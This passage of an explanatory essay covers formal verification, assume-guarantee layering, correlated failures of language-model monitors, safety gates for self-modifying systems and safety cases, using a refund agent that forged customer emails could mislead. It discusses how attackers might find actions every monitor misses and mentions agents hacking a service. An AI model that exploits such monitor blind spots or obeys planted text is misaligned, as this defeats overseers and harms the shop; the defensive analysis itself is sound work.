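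In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody can write an accurate world model for the most worrying threats, because physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like complete sets of formal rules. He also argued that nobody can measure the initial conditions well enough. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, a verifier would need the rules of human biology and the state of the bodies the molecule might enter.

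Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has precise models of its own materials. Like Melo and colleagues, he recommended designing systems to be verifiable. Critics answered that engineers get those models largely from experiments and add large safety margins for whatever the models leave out. One defender of the physics argument replied that scientists usually know what each approximation omits and can do a more exact calculation when needed.

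Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't specify how wet the road is, so the dispute about fundamental physics doesn't settle much. A more useful reply to Dickson is to prove the property for a range of conditions. If the speed is at most 22 metres per second and the brakes slow the car by at least 4 metres per second squared, the car always stops within 60.5 metres. The proof needs only limits on the measurements, but the car has to brake much earlier than is usually necessary. This works for cars because engineers know which few quantities matter, but nobody has such a list for the effects of a new molecule on the human body.

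In the exchange, Omohundro wanted to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is a narrower goal than proving that an AI behaves safely. This would take software with no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and the proofs of the past few months bear that out. But a critic noted that showing a program is secure is much easier than showing it harms nothing else. A proof that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server would need a model of that server and of every other system the program might reach. Another critic objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure outside the protected systems.

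Dalrymple also set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The original plan was to develop tools for writing world models and specifications, build AI systems that use the tools to produce solutions with proofs, and test them in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a planned £18 million grant for a new laboratory to build the AI systems, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly. It shifted the programme towards the modelling and verification tools, which would be necessary for the 2024 proposal no matter which model writes the proofs.

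### Which tasks admit a checkable proof

A task admits a useful proof if people can state what they want in terms the checker can work with. Keles compares software to a car. The engine has a precise job, while no formula says what makes a seat comfortable, and the parts of a program closest to its users tend to be like the seat. Many tasks have a part of each kind:

| Work the model produces | What a proof can show | What it leaves open |
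|---|---|---|
| Compression program | Every file comes back unchanged | Whether other programs call it correctly |
| Mathematical argument | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended |
| Braking controller | The car stops in time within the stated ranges | Whether the road and the speed stay within them |
| Refund decision | It follows from the shop's rules and the recorded facts | Whether the mug is broken |
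| Reply to a customer | The amount matches the order record | Whether the reply is true and helpful |

As with open-ended text in general, no complete specification exists for the last row.

For some tasks, checking the model's answer is enough, without a general proof. If the task is to plan a delivery route shorter than 100 kilometres, software can add up the distances and confirm that the route visits every address. This check doesn't depend on how the model found the route. Showing that no shorter route exists is harder and requires a proof, because the claim covers every possible route.

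The shop could use this approach for its refund rules. Before any customer's email arrives, the model would write a single program that applies the rules, and the shop would deploy it only with a proof that it follows them. No email could then change how the program applies the rules, though a forged note could still mislead a model that extracts the facts from the email.

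## Combining partial guarantees into one safety argument

A verified refund program applies the shop's rules correctly, but its decision is right only if the facts it receives are right. Its proof is therefore only part of the safety argument, and other safeguards have to supply the rest. Engineers combine these parts through assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove a property of each layer of a system on the assumption that the layer before it works correctly.

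Each layer has a contract of the form "if A holds, then G holds". Two layers fit together when the guarantee G of one implies the assumption A of the next. For example, the cap on refunds depends on the assumption that the agent can't edit payment records. The permission system guarantees this by giving the agent no tool for editing them, but it relies on the agent being unable to get around the software that enforces permissions. Every chain ends in assumptions that no layer guarantees. If one of these is false, the guarantees that depend on it may not hold for the system, even though their proofs are valid.

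### Three layers for a care robot

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose such a chain for agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

| Layer | Assumes | Checks | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan, before the robot observes anything | The plan fits the request and breaks no rule |
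| Operational | The user layer's promise | Sensor data, against the operational design domain | The robot acts only in conditions it is approved for |
| Functional | The operational layer's promise | The robot's movements, continuously | No collision or excessive force, and a correction or safe stop after any violation |

If Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, the operational layer drops the robot's visit there. If a resident steps into the corridor, the functional layer makes the robot wait. Each guarantee holds only with some probability.

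Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three layers because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. A plan may be acceptable if Room 15 is open but not if it is closed, so checking the plan alone is not enough. Checking the room does not show whether someone will walk in front of the robot. A single check during movement would come too late to stop an unauthorised plan from starting.

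The point about timing is right, but the claim that three layers are required is weaker than it sounds. Bensalem and colleagues would count a single program that made all three checks at the right moments as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so no single program could be a counterexample. Their better reason for separate layers is that auditors can measure each layer's failure rate.

They also admit several gaps. An ordinary contract is all or nothing, so if the corridor gets slightly darker than the approved limit, the functional layer's guarantee lapses completely. They would like guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation. This requires measuring how far conditions have moved past the limit. Such measures exist for light and speed but not for the meaning of text. The design also doesn't cover agents that mislead each other.

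### Required layers and backup layers

If a system is safe only when every layer works, the failure probabilities add up to an upper limit:

chance that at least one layer fails ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ.

The chance that at least one layer fails is at most the sum of the layers' failure rates, whether or not the failures are independent. In an illustration by Bensalem and colleagues, the three layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time, so the system is safe at least 77% of the time. Strong layers can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer failed 25% of the time, the guaranteed minimum would be only 73%, even if the other two layers each failed just 1% of the time.

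They also get a tighter figure of 83% by adding back the cases where two layers fail together. This is an upper limit, though they call it a lower one, because the correction counts the cases where all three layers fail an extra time. Their exact figure for the same rates is 82.6%.

Backup layers do the same job, so the system fails only if all of them miss the same violation. For two monitors,

chance that both miss = q₁ × (chance that the second misses what the first missed).

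If two monitors each miss 1% of violations and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.01%. If the second instead misses half of the violations that the first misses, together they miss 0.5%, or 50 times as many.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) points out that even a rare shared cause can account for most joint failures. Suppose both of the shop's monitors rely on the same order record, and an error in it makes both miss in 0.1% of cases. Both then miss in about 0.11% of cases overall, and over nine tenths of those joint misses come from errors in the record.

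Shared failures have the opposite effect on required layers. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives figures for two steps that each fail 5% of the time. With the measured correlation, the chance that at least one fails is 8.3%, compared with 9.75% under independence, and the chance that both fail is 1.67% instead of 0.25%. A company that assumes independence would be slightly too cautious about required layers but far too optimistic about backups.

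### Do language models fail together?

Different checkers are likely to share failures, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and some cases are hard for any checker. Instructions can also mislead several checkers in the same way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that ambiguous specifications misled human programmers in this way, which is one reason their separately written programs shared failures.

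Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards missed the same actions in a set of 560 agent actions that should be blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
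| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught only about half of what the first one missed, while the patterns' misses were nearly independent of the judge's. The last figure comes from seven actions, so the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

Yang also found that improving one layer doesn't always improve the whole stack. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern layer's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. None of these tests included an attacker, who could search for an action that every layer misses. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection they weren't written for.

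A second copy of the same model is probably the worst choice for a backup. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks with pairs of agents and scored the results without a language model. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different company made no further measurable difference.

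Larger panels help less than you would expect from their size. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors. Backups that share some failures can still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found that combining several AI-written versions of a program improved reliability on average.

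Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid assuming that a system's stages succeed or fail independently. They measure how often the stages succeed together, then calculate the lowest overall reliability compatible with those measurements. For one four-stage system, ten measurements guaranteed a reliability of at least 25%, and four more raised this to 41%. The guarantee is valid but far too low for most uses.

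### When the model changes after approval

All these rates describe particular models, and companies replace models often. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies the extreme case of a system that keeps proposing changes to its own weights, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate should accept many good changes while the sum of its probabilities of accepting a bad one stays bounded.

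A gate can be a classifier that judges each change by some of its features. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, a stricter classifier also rejects more of the safe ones. Suppose the system proposes a million changes and the probabilities of a false acceptance may total at most 1, which allows one in a million for each change. For one assumed degree of overlap, Scrivens calculates that the best possible classifier would accept about 87 safe changes in a million, while a verifier would accept about 500,000.

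The verifier's guarantee covers a declared set of situations. Suppose an approved controller keeps a robot at least a distance m from every obstacle on 100 test routes, and changing the weights by an amount s shifts the robot's path by at most L × s. Then every change smaller than

r = m/L

is safe on those routes. With m = 0.326 and an estimated L of 44.57, r is about 0.0073.

The comparison favours the verifier, which accepts half the changes only because they are small enough to fit within r. In Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), the verifier accepted no changes of the size used to test the classifiers. The verifier is also a yes-or-no rule based on one feature, the size of the change. Its advantage comes from a proof that no unsafe change is smaller than r, which means that safe and unsafe changes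 don't fully overlap in size and the theorem doesn't apply.

For language models, the verified region is tiny. Scrivens calculates that for a model with 7 billion weights, the region has room for about two steps of further training. In a test on GPT-2, "safe" meant only that the model still predicted text reasonably well. The companion paper reports training a 7-billion-weight model and re-checking it each time it left the region. The result depends heavily on how thorough the check is. All 42 re-checks passed with ten test prompts, but 20 of 49 failed with 50 prompts.

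The shop's situation is simpler because it approves one fixed model at a time. The cap, the identity rule and the permissions hold for any model, so their proofs remain valid after an update, but the shop has to measure error rates again.

The shop also has to notice when the model changes. In Yang's study, the provider replaced the requested version of one judge with another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field that recorded the version for each call. The shop should log that field and pass refund decisions to employees if the version changes unexpectedly.

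### Safety cases

A safety case is the written form of such an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as an evidence-based argument that a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. A common format consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

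One published example for frontier models, the most capable AI models, is a template by Goemans and colleagues. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a cyber-inability argument, meaning its main claim is that the model can't carry out harmful cyberattacks. The evidence is the model's results on tests of its abilities, because nobody can derive its limits from its design. The argument then has to explain why a model that fails those tests would also fail at a real attack.

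That main claim would be hard to defend for the strongest current models, because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Researchers at the institute have also sketched a control safety case, an argument that the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause harm. This kind of case suits the refund agent better, because a forged note could make its model act against the shop.

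### The refund agent's argument

The shop's safety case could have one claim for each layer:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What supports the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision is "refund", "replace" or "refuse" | Constrained decoding | The software follows the grammar exactly | Tests of that software |
| No email can add a step to the plan | The planning model never receives the email | The interpreter runs only the plan | Review of the interpreter's code |
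| No refund goes out without an identity check for that order | A runtime monitor | The identity tool rejects made-up details | Tests of the tool |
| The agent can't edit orders or payment records | Permissions checked with a solver | The agent can't get around them | A payment service on a separate machine |
| Refunds never exceed what the customer paid | A proof of the payment service's code | The payment records are correct | The permissions in the row above |
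| At most one decision in 200 is wrong | 600 graded emails without an error | The model stays the same, and future emails resemble the sample | The version log for the model, but nothing for the emails |

To combine statistical claims, the shop has to add up both the error rates and the chances that the limits are wrong. Suppose another sample shows with 95% confidence that the identity tool errs on at most 0.1% of emails. Together, the two kinds of error then affect at most 0.6% of emails. Each limit had a 5% chance of being wrong, so the shop can state the combined limit with only 90% confidence.

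The last row of the table is the weakest part of the argument. A customer who falsely reports a broken mug can meet the conditions in every other row and still get a refund. An attacker who finds a story that always works could order goods, keep them and get every payment back without exceeding the cap.

Adding a second language model as a judge would help only a little, because it would process the same story and might make the same mistake. Requiring the customer to return the mug would help more, since a warehouse worker's inspection doesn't depend on the email or on any model. Return postage costs money and the process takes time, so the shop might require returns only for expensive items.

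For everything else, the payment service could limit the agent to $2,000 in refunds a day and send any further requests to an employee. The limit holds whatever the emails contain, so the agent's mistakes and successful frauds can't cost the shop more than $2,000 a day in refunds. But an attacker could use up the limit every morning, leaving honest customers to wait for an employee.
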